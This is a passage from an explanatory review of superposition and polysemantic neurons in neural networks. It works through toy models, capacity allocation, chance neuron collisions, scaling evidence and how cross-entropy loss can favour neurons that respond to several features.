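In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first. The most important ones kept their own dimensions until the features became even rarer. A purely linear network, without the final ReLU, always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest.

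The ReLU matters because of how it treats interference. For a linear network on suitable data, the loss is roughly

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a nonlinearity, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total. If the final ReLU is present and only feature i is active, feature j's output receives Wⱼ·Wᵢ. When that is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap adds no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, although it weakens the real signal a little. When features are sparse enough, most inputs have at most one active feature, and most of the interference disappears.

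Several outside researchers, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt that superposition occurs in these toy models. Adding a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but makes the reconstruction worse, which shows that sharing improves the loss. It is less certain how far this carries over to real networks, because the artificial features are independent by default, the network is trained only to reproduce them, and the setup has more features than dimensions by design.

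### Two features in one unit

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. It has two independent features of equal importance, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network has one linear hidden unit and no biases. It can dedicate the unit to x₁, or share it between both features by setting h = x₁ − x₂ and reading them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Sharing the unit gives four cases.

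| x₁, x₂ | Probability | h | Recovered values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, so its expected loss is 2p². A dedicated unit recovers x₁ perfectly but always outputs 0 for x₂, which gives a loss of 1 whenever x₂ is active, or p on average. Sharing has the lower expected loss when 2p² < p, which means p < ½. At p = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for a dedicated unit. A bias would let the dedicated unit output the average value of x₂ instead of 0, but this only reduces its expected loss to p(1 − p), or 0.0475.

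The advantage depends on the nonlinear readout. The best linear prediction of either feature from h explains half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. At p = 0.05, the ReLU readout explains about 95%. A researcher who tested for x₂ with a linear probe could conclude that the layer represents x₂ poorly, even though a later layer could recover it almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of two such features, this time with continuous values, and mapped which solution was best. The best solution changed abruptly from ignoring the second feature to sharing the unit between both features, or to dedicating the unit to the second. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. When both features are common and important, he found another solution in which both weights are about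 1/√2, so the unit registers roughly the sum of the two features without distinguishing them. He also found that some of the transitions are gradual.

### When the hidden units are ReLU neurons

The trick in the example needs a unit that can go negative, because h = −1 identifies x₂. A ReLU neuron can't output negative values, so if h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), it outputs 0 when only x₂ is active, just as it does when neither feature is. Positive weights don't help either. Suppose x₁ alone produces an activation of 2 and x₂ alone produces 1. A readout that increases with the activation and responds to x₂ will respond at least as strongly to x₁. For features to share ReLU neurons and remain distinguishable, the network has to represent them with patterns across several neurons.

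The hidden layer in the first toy model has no nonlinearity, and so no privileged basis, which limits what it can show about individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx) and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Inputs on which each feature is active | Best solution |
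|---|---|
| 50% or more | All five neurons represent one feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons represent one feature each; the other two share three features |
| 15% | Two neurons represent one feature each; the other three share five |
| 12% | One neuron represents one feature; the other four share six |
| 5% to 8% | All five neurons share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features corresponds to a pair of neurons |

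In the second row, the two shared neurons form a kind of binary code, in which one feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the last row, five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helps represent four features. Clean and polysemantic neurons can therefore exist in the same layer, as they do in real networks.

This toy model has a serious weakness. Copying the input doesn't require a hidden nonlinearity, so the ReLU only hinders the task, and the model learns to avoid its effect. For instance, if the hidden layer has biases, they become positive enough during training to keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear.

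To make the ReLU useful, Elhage and colleagues changed the task from copying each feature to computing its absolute value. Features could now be negative, and the input and output weights could differ. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With three features and six neurons, the trained network did this. With 100 features and 40 neurons, dedicated neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were active on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron was still monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons mixed features slightly. At 3%, a small number mixed many features of low importance, and at 0.1% all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network still approximated the absolute values usefully, so it was computing with shared neurons and not just storing information in them.

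They traced one way the network limited the damage. A neuron might receive one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, then send its activation to the first feature's output with weight ½ and to the second's with weight 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron sends the correct 1 to that feature's output but an unwanted 4 to the second's. If the second feature is −1, the neuron sends the correct 1 to the second feature's output and only an unwanted ¼ to the first's. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on the second feature's output. Another neuron strongly inhibits that output whenever the first feature would interfere with it, and the output's own ReLU removes what is left.

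Many neurons in these networks had one large weight and several smaller ones. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature, while their weak activations came from a mix of features. The weak activations of neurons in language models are often mixed too, which makes superposition a more plausible explanation for why those neurons are polysemantic. However, other causes could produce the same pattern.

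### Who gets a dedicated neuron?

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 if no other feature's direction overlaps with Wᵢ, and they set it to 0 if the network ignores the feature. In the example with one shared unit, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Each of the three directions in a plane has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Capacity thus works like a fraction of a dimension, and the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

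Given that limit, training should give each small increase in capacity to the feature where it would reduce the loss most. In the best allocation, features that share dimensions therefore all have the same marginal value, meaning that giving any of them a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal value is still above that common level when its capacity reaches 1. The network ignores a feature whose marginal value is below that level even at zero capacity.

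Sharing a dimension between features makes sense only if returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second. If returns increase, the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and others nothing. Sparsity determines which case holds in a model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly. The task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is a feature's importance, with fewer hidden units than features. Each hidden unit squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis, k = E[xᵢ⁴], is the measure of sparsity here, and it is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large.

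If λ is the common marginal value in suitable units, the best solution is:

- a full dimension if vᵢ > λ
- a shared dimension if 2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ
- nothing if vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1).

Features share dimensions only when their kurtosis k is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, takes values spread evenly around zero, k = 9/(5p), so sharing starts only when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and a feature can get part of a dimension even if it is only about a seventeenth as important as one that gets a full dimension.

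A feature can also get its own dimension by being important enough, however rare the features are. With six features and three hidden units, this always happens in this model when the feature is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others. But in the copying model of Elhage and colleagues, with the same numbers of features and units, a feature could be orders of magnitude more important than the rest and still share a dimension. The result depends on the task and the activation function, so we can't use these thresholds to work out which features in a language model should have clean neurons.

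A feature with a capacity of 1 has a dimension to itself, but it may still be spread over many neurons, because capacity stays the same if we rotate all of the directions together. How features share dimensions also affects how mixed the neurons must be. In the copying model, features often share in small separate groups, such as opposite pairs, and with the right choice of axes each unit would mix only a few features. In the quadratic model, all of the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each unit mixes many of them whatever the axes.

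### Does sharing pay when neurons have to compute?

MLP neurons both store features and compute new ones, and computing is harder. Suppose a layer has to calculate many pairwise ANDs, such as "the text is in French and is about music". Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that a shallow network of width m can't handle every task of this kind once there are more than about m²/log m outputs. The same width can store exponentially many features if only a few are active at once. The limit on computation is much lower but still well above m, so neurons can share computation too.

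Another construction that they review, by Hänni and colleagues, connects each ReLU neuron to a random selection of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two of its features are active. The network checks whether two particular features are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other pairs of active features also make some of these neurons fire, but the average is still accurate if few features are active at once. The network therefore computes the correct answers even though every neuron is extremely polysemantic.

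Training won't necessarily find such a network, even though one exists. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments from 2025 and 2026 that cast doubt on the fourth premise. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network's design had added a linear component to the task that mixed the features together. When they removed that component, the loss advantage disappeared.

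Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without the linear component. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. To check that these patterns mattered, they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons that encode another. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested.

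Raising the error to a higher power penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, which would explain why it leads the network to spread the error over all the features. But the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues learned to share neurons between features under ordinary squared error. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on the details of the task as well as on the loss, and a shortage of neurons doesn't guarantee that it will. Language models train on yet another loss, so neither result establishes whether they share neurons.

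Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that computation is a more basic constraint than the number of neurons. An ordinary MLP layer uses the same amount of computation on a neuron whether or not it fires, so it makes sense for each neuron to represent several features. If a network only used computation on active neurons, it could replace one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones for the same amount of computation and avoid the interference. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

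### Superposition and the size of language models

If real models benefit from superposition, the benefit might show up in how their performance improves with size. A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly following a power law. Liu and colleagues investigated whether superposition could explain this.

One study used a version of the copying model in which some features are more common than others, and controlled superposition through weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most common features. When the study reversed weight decay to push the length of every feature's vector toward 1, the network represented all the features, with overlapping vectors.

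When superposition is weak, nearly all of the loss comes from features the network doesn't represent, so it depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1) in the ideal case, where m is the network's width. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two features' directions is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions, although the loss fell faster when α was above about 1.5. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

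Liu and colleagues then looked for the same relationship in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that converts the model's final state into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They also fitted the models' losses with a formula that separates the part due to width from a part that doesn't depend on model size. The part due to width fell as a power of 1/m with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

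The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there are many more tokens than dimensions, so some of their vectors must overlap, and vectors pointing in random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The agreement in the loss is more striking, but other theories can also produce a loss that falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the processing in the transformer's layers, which also contributes to the loss. They argue that in well-proportioned models this contribution should be about as large as the one from width and shrink in a similar way, but they don't derive this. They also don't explain why language models would reach strong superposition without reversed weight decay.

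Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers. It therefore supports the premise that sharing dimensions lowers the loss, but it doesn't measure MLP neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* provides more direct evidence of a trade-off in language models. Its models lost performance with a new activation function and regained it after a further change.

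Superposition should also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. An attacker could slightly activate many overlapping directions at once, so that their interference adds up. In the copying model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Stevinson and colleagues in which successful attacks on a small classifier fell to zero out of 1,000 once it had a dimension for every class. Results from larger networks are mixed. One group found signs that networks trained to resist attacks have less superposition, while another found that such training can increase the number of features.

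### From overlapping features to mixed neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least some of its neurons must respond to several features. But finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to show that a network uses superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance during training, even when there are enough of them for every feature.

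For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of directions. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check both conditions in a toy model because the features are known, but in a trained language model they first have to estimate the features, and their estimates may be wrong.

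Some of the closest evidence from real neurons comes from a 2023 study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues. In early layers, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated sequences of words. Adding the activations of just three of these neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. We would expect this if the network identifies features by patterns across shared neurons. But the study didn't try to show that the layer represented more features than it had neurons, and the neurons might instead be responding to combinations of finer features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

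## Mixed neurons when there are enough neurons

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but a layer with enough neurons for every feature can have polysemantic neurons too. Its features may be orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons, it may not represent features as directions, or it may use a code that has no separate features. Training can also put several features on the same neuron by chance.

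### Orthogonal features that don't line up with neurons

Take two features whose strengths s₁ and s₂ are each 0 or 1, and give each feature its own neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, the activations become

a₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and a₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feature 2 only | −0.71 | 0.71 |
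| Both | 0 | 1.41 |

Both neurons now respond to both features. But a later layer can still recover the features exactly, even when both are active, because s₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and s₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The feature directions are orthogonal, so this is not superposition. A researcher who found the right rotation would get one coordinate per feature, which would be impossible if the features outnumbered the dimensions.

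The nonlinearity in an MLP layer discourages this arrangement. A ReLU neuron can't output −0.71, so neuron 1 would need a bias of at least 0.71, and it would then be active even when neither feature was present. Some tasks favour mixed directions anyway. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight line segments, using some neurons that take x + y as input and others that take x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

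One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, so each neuron represents only one. The label "polysemantic" is safer in a case that Scherlis and colleagues suggest, where a neuron combines features that are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. Academic citations and Korean text come close to this, so a useful computation like multiplication probably doesn't explain why a neuron responds to both.

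A neuron can also look mixed because the researcher has left out a variable. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, trained a recurrent network to track its position relative to three objects as it moved through a series of rooms. Each neuron encoded the position of one object. But the objects' positions were correlated, so a researcher who knew about only two of them would have concluded that the neurons for the third were mixed.

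### Features that are not directions

If a feature is a direction, a stronger activation means more of the same feature. A network could instead use different activation strengths to represent different features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an example with three features, A, B and C, that never occur together. A single neuron outputs x = 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The output layer computes three scores from x and applies a softmax, which gives the highest score the highest probability.

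| Feature | x | Score for A: x | Score for B: 3x − 3 | Score for C: 5x − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | **7** |

The correct score is the highest in every row, and multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the network give its answer a probability close to 1.

Anthropic found something similar in a trained one-layer language model. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron was active to distinguish the two cases. The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly. However, the researchers had trained this model to keep very few neurons active and had cut the path that normally carries information around the MLP layer, which severely limited its performance. The example shows that training can produce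 such a code, but not that it is common in ordinary models.

Black and colleagues also found some evidence in an ordinary network, InceptionV1. Scaling the activations of one layer changed what later layers represented, which we wouldn't expect if only the activations' direction mattered. But simple linear methods for reading and changing features often work, so non-linear features probably make up only part of what a typical network represents.

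### Codes with no separate features

In the binary code for sixteen coloured shapes, described earlier, each of the four neurons is on for eight items, which need not share a colour or shape. A later layer can identify an item from the pattern across all four neurons, but no neuron or direction needs to stand for "red" or "triangle".

Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. In his informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah treats each combination of colour and shape as a feature. That gives sixteen features in four dimensions, which he calls maximal superposition. But we could also say that the network has simply numbered the items and that the code has no meaningful features to separate. On that view, the neurons are polysemantic without superposition.

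Dense codes are most plausible when a network has to memorise many arbitrary items. They make generalisation harder, because a later layer usually can't use a linear function to select all the items that share a property, such as being red. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their toy model would learn a dense binary code with more features that were sparse enough, but with ten features it went no further than representing each one with a pair of neurons.

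### How chance can put two features on one neuron

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own and doing so would work just as well. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity*. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyzes the mechanism in a variant of the copying model from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

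The network has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n, and it has no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with strength 1. If Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, an input containing only that feature produces the hidden activations Wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term is the error in reconstructing the feature that is present, and the second is the interference with the other outputs. The last is an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

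The reconstruction is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies both conditions. Putting two features on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1 also satisfies them, because the dot product is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. The penalty is λ per feature in both arrangements, so their losses are equal and the outcome depends on where training starts.

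Training starts from small random weights, so each feature is spread thinly over all m neurons. Improving the reconstruction makes every weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, the weight that connects feature i to neuron k changes in size at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(|Wᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

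Weights larger than the threshold θ grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the small weights disappear, Wᵢ gets closer to length 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates more weights. The number of remaining weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, until only one is left. This is usually the weight that happened to be largest at the start.

Sometimes two features have their largest starting weights, of sizes a and b, on the same neuron. What happens next depends on the signs of those weights.

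- **Same sign:** The dot product is positive, so the features interfere. The interference pushes the weight of size a down with strength ab² and the weight of size b down with strength a²b. The smaller weight therefore shrinks faster, and its feature usually has to settle on another neuron.
- **Opposite signs:** The dot product is negative, so the ReLU removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. Both stay, and the neuron is polysemantic.

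The penalty makes each feature settle on a single neuron, but it doesn't cause the original coincidence. Without the penalty, the hidden layer would have no privileged basis, and each feature would stay spread over many neurons. In the team's experiments with the penalty, every weight ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1.

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues had similarly found, in the earlier *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, that training with random noise makes neurons fire rarely and specialise. But Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron looks the same after a rotation, so it can't make features line up with neurons unless something else, such as a nonlinearity, singles out the axes.

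Noise could also use up spare neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, mentions dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training and can lead a network to store features redundantly. If the network keeps three copies of each feature, a layer with twice as many neurons as features has too few to give every copy its own neuron.

### How many collisions to expect

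The expected number of collisions follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem, in which a fairly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday because it contains so many pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The two features in a pair have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of lasting collisions is therefore

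n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

Another way of counting gives the same answer. The first count looks doubtful when m is close to n, because more than two features may start on the same neuron and those that lose a same-sign collision have to go somewhere else. In the second count, each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, making 2m places. If the features end up scattered at random with at most one in each place, both places on a given neuron are filled with probability about (n/2m)². Multiplying by m neurons gives n²/(4m) again.

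The team tested the formula by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, as predicted, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. The formula gives these values for 256 features:

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of neurons | Share of features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
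| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 16,384 (not tested) | 1 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

With 256 neurons, 64 should hold two features, 128 should hold one and 64 should hold none. Half of the features would share a neuron even though a quarter of the neurons were unused.

This is superposition under the broader definition of Shi and colleagues, because the two directions overlap and a decoder can recover both features as long as they rarely occur together. It is not superposition in the usual sense, because the network has no more features than dimensions. To identify layers with more features than dimensions, Shi and colleagues use a separate measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension.

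The model produces much less mixing than we see in language models. At most a quarter of its neurons should be polysemantic, and each can represent only two features, so it can't produce a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also relies on hidden units that can output negative numbers, which ReLU neurons can't do.

The report suggests that context, instead of the sign, could distinguish two features that share a neuron. Anthropic found such a neuron in another one-layer model trained to have sparse activations. It fired on "it" followed by "'s", on "and" followed by a slash, and on "many" or "some" followed by "of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model could still make sensible predictions for each by combining the neuron's activation with information from the residual stream. Context could let more than two features share a neuron,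 but the collision formula doesn't cover that case.

Another limitation is the L1 penalty on activations, which developers rarely use when training ordinary models. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that such penalties are not the main reason modern networks have a privileged basis. Nonlinearities might also make each feature settle on one neuron, but the paper leaves this for future work.

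### What if the features occur together?

In a comment on the report, a reader objected that the result depends on never showing the network two features at once. Two features with opposite weights on one neuron cancel out when both are present, as in the earlier two-feature example. Sharing a neuron may still be worthwhile when neurons are scarce, but when there are enough, separate neurons would avoid the cancellation. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough.

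The team agreed that the assumption mattered and that someone should test it. They replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected each feature's tendency to settle on one neuron to dominate most of the time.

Even if separate neurons would be better, training may not find them. Suppose two features already share a neuron and all their other weights are zero. To separate them, training has to give one of them a small weight ε on an unused neuron. This reduces the error on inputs with both features in proportion to ε², but raises the L1 penalty in proportion to ε. When ε is small, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so small training steps will not separate the features. If features rarely occur together, this should matter most early in training, before each feature has settled on a single neuron.

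Dorrell and colleagues studied when it is best for neurons to mix variables even though there are neurons to spare. Their theory covers linear networks that must reconstruct every variable exactly, keep all activations at zero or above, and use as little energy as possible, where energy is the sum of the squared activations and squared weights.

They explain the result with a neuron that outputs s₁ + s₂ + b, where the bias b is just large enough to keep the output nonnegative. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons would each need a bias of 1, which contributes 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which contributes 4, so separate neurons are better. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, which contributes 1.44, so mixing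 is better.

Whether neurons mix therefore depends on whether extreme combinations appear in the data. In one example, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones. The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, including one that had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. Removing extreme combinations from the training data made the neurons much more mixed. Correlations that left every extreme combination possible had less effect.

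The same comparison is simple for features that are either 0 or 1 and usually 0. If one neuron responds to both features with a weight of 1, it outputs 2 when they occur together, which uses 2² = 4 units of energy. Two separate neurons would use 1² + 1² = 2. The two arrangements use the same energy on all other inputs, so separate neurons are better if the features ever occur together. If the features never occur together in the data, there is no energy saving from separating them, which supports the reader's objection.

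But this result describes the best solution, which training may not reach. It also assumes exact reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best solution ignored very rare combinations, a result closer to the team's reply.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that frequent co-occurrence has the opposite effect in sparse autoencoders, causing them to merge features whether or not the features are correlated. These autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately while keeping few units active, and using one unit for two features that often occur together keeps fewer units active than using two. A penalty on squared activity instead favours separate units for such features. So whether co-occurrence separates or merges features depends on what training penalises.

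### What should happen in a wider layer?

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if we add neurons while the features stay the same.

| Cause of mixing | Prediction as the layer gets wider |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixing mostly disappears once there are enough neurons to represent and compute every feature separately |
| Chance collisions | The number of polysemantic neurons falls gradually, in proportion to 1/m, and reaches about one when m is n²/4 |
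| Extreme combinations missing from the data | Mixing continues, because it is still the best solution with any number of spare neurons |
| A task that combines features, such as multiplication | Mixing continues, because the extra neurons only make the approximation more accurate |
| Strength-based codes | Mixing continues if training still penalises active neurons |

Superposition and chance are easiest to tell apart just beyond the point where there are enough neurons. If each feature needs only one neuron, a network with 256 features and 512 neurons has no shortage that could explain any remaining mixing. The collision formula still predicts about 32 polysemantic neurons by chance. Toy models with wider layers tend to have clearer neurons, but that trend is consistent with both explanations, so a test has to measure how quickly mixing declines as layers widen.

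This is hard to do in a language model because nobody knows how many features it has, and a wider model may represent more of them. If the number of features doubles whenever the number of neurons doubles, the collision formula predicts the same share of polysemantic neurons at every size. Superposition could also persist however wide the model gets. So finding polysemantic neurons in a wider language model doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

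Training the same network again from different random weights could help identify why a neuron is mixed. Chance collisions should involve different pairs of features each time, whereas missing combinations in the data should tend to produce the same pairs. Superposition is harder to identify this way, because the data influence which features share neurons, but the starting weights can too.

The causes also call for different remedies. A wider layer could remove superposition, though it would have to be much larger, perhaps still manageably so. *Incidental polysemanticity* considers this much less realistic for chance collisions, since the number of neurons needed grows with the square of the number of features. It suggests changing the course of training instead. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same,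 add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Ideally, each copy would then come to represent one feature. The paper doesn't test this method. It might not work if the cause is a shortage of neurons, because the new copy could come to represent other features as well.

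## Why the training loss can favour a mixed neuron

Superposition and chance collisions do not rule out a design that would give a language model clean neurons. Bricken and colleagues argue that the training loss is an obstacle, because it can reward a neuron for responding to several unrelated features even when superposition is impossible. A language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

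### Models with one active neuron

Bricken and colleagues reached this view after trying to build models without superposition. They expected such models to perform much worse than ordinary ones, but thought that even a poor model with clean neurons would be useful for research. They tried several times to make activations sparse during training, and in the most extreme case only one neuron was active on each input.

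That limit rules out superposition, because a layer with one active neuron can't represent a feature as a pattern across several. Two features either share a neuron or use different ones, whose directions are orthogonal. Yet some neurons responded to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that a model can often lower its loss more by representing several features ambiguously than by representing one clearly and ignoring the rest.

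### One neuron and four features

Their example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present on each input, all four are equally common, and each predicts a different next token. The model's prediction can depend only on whether the neuron is on, so the model divides its probability equally among the tokens that are possible given the neuron's state.

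| The neuron fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it is silent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (never fires) | ln 4 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | 0 | ln 3 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

A neuron that fires on both A and B gives a lower loss than one that fires only on A. The neuron that fires only on A identifies the correct token a quarter of the time and leaves three possibilities otherwise, while the mixed neuron always leaves two.

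The same calculation works for a neuron that fires on k of n equally common features. The average loss is

(k/n) ln k + ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k) = ln n − H(k/n)

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a signal that is on for a fraction q of the time. H is largest at q = ½, so the loss is lowest when the neuron fires on half of the features. With 100 features, a neuron for one feature leaves a loss of 4.55, and a neuron for 50 features leaves 3.91.

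*Some Properties of Splitting Criteria* (Breiman, 1996) proves a more general result for decision trees, which classify examples through a series of yes-or-no tests. A neuron that is either on or off acts as one such test. Under the entropy criterion, which corresponds to cross-entropy, the best test divides the examples as evenly as possible while keeping each class whole. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't always favour mixing. If feature A were present on half of all inputs, the best neuron would fire on A alone.

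Most features in language are much rarer than that, which makes mixing more advantageous. Suppose ten features are each present on 0.1% of inputs, never together, and each predicts a token that never occurs otherwise. A neuron for one of them lowers the average loss by H(0.001), or about 0.008. A neuron for all ten lowers it by H(0.01), or about 0.056, seven times as much. Ten separate neurons would lower it by 0.079, but if only one neuron is available, the mixed neuron gives the lower loss.

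Many different mixtures may also work almost equally well. In a small simulation with ten classes of random sizes, Breiman found about 40 groups of classes that each contained between 49% and 51% of the examples. A neuron in the same position could combine many different sets of features, whether or not a person would see a connection between them.

This assumes that every feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted one token and C and D predicted another, grouping A with B would bring the loss to zero, but grouping A with C would leave it at ln 2. Cross-entropy should therefore favour neurons that combine features with similar consequences. Such a neuron could still look polysemantic to someone who examined only its inputs.

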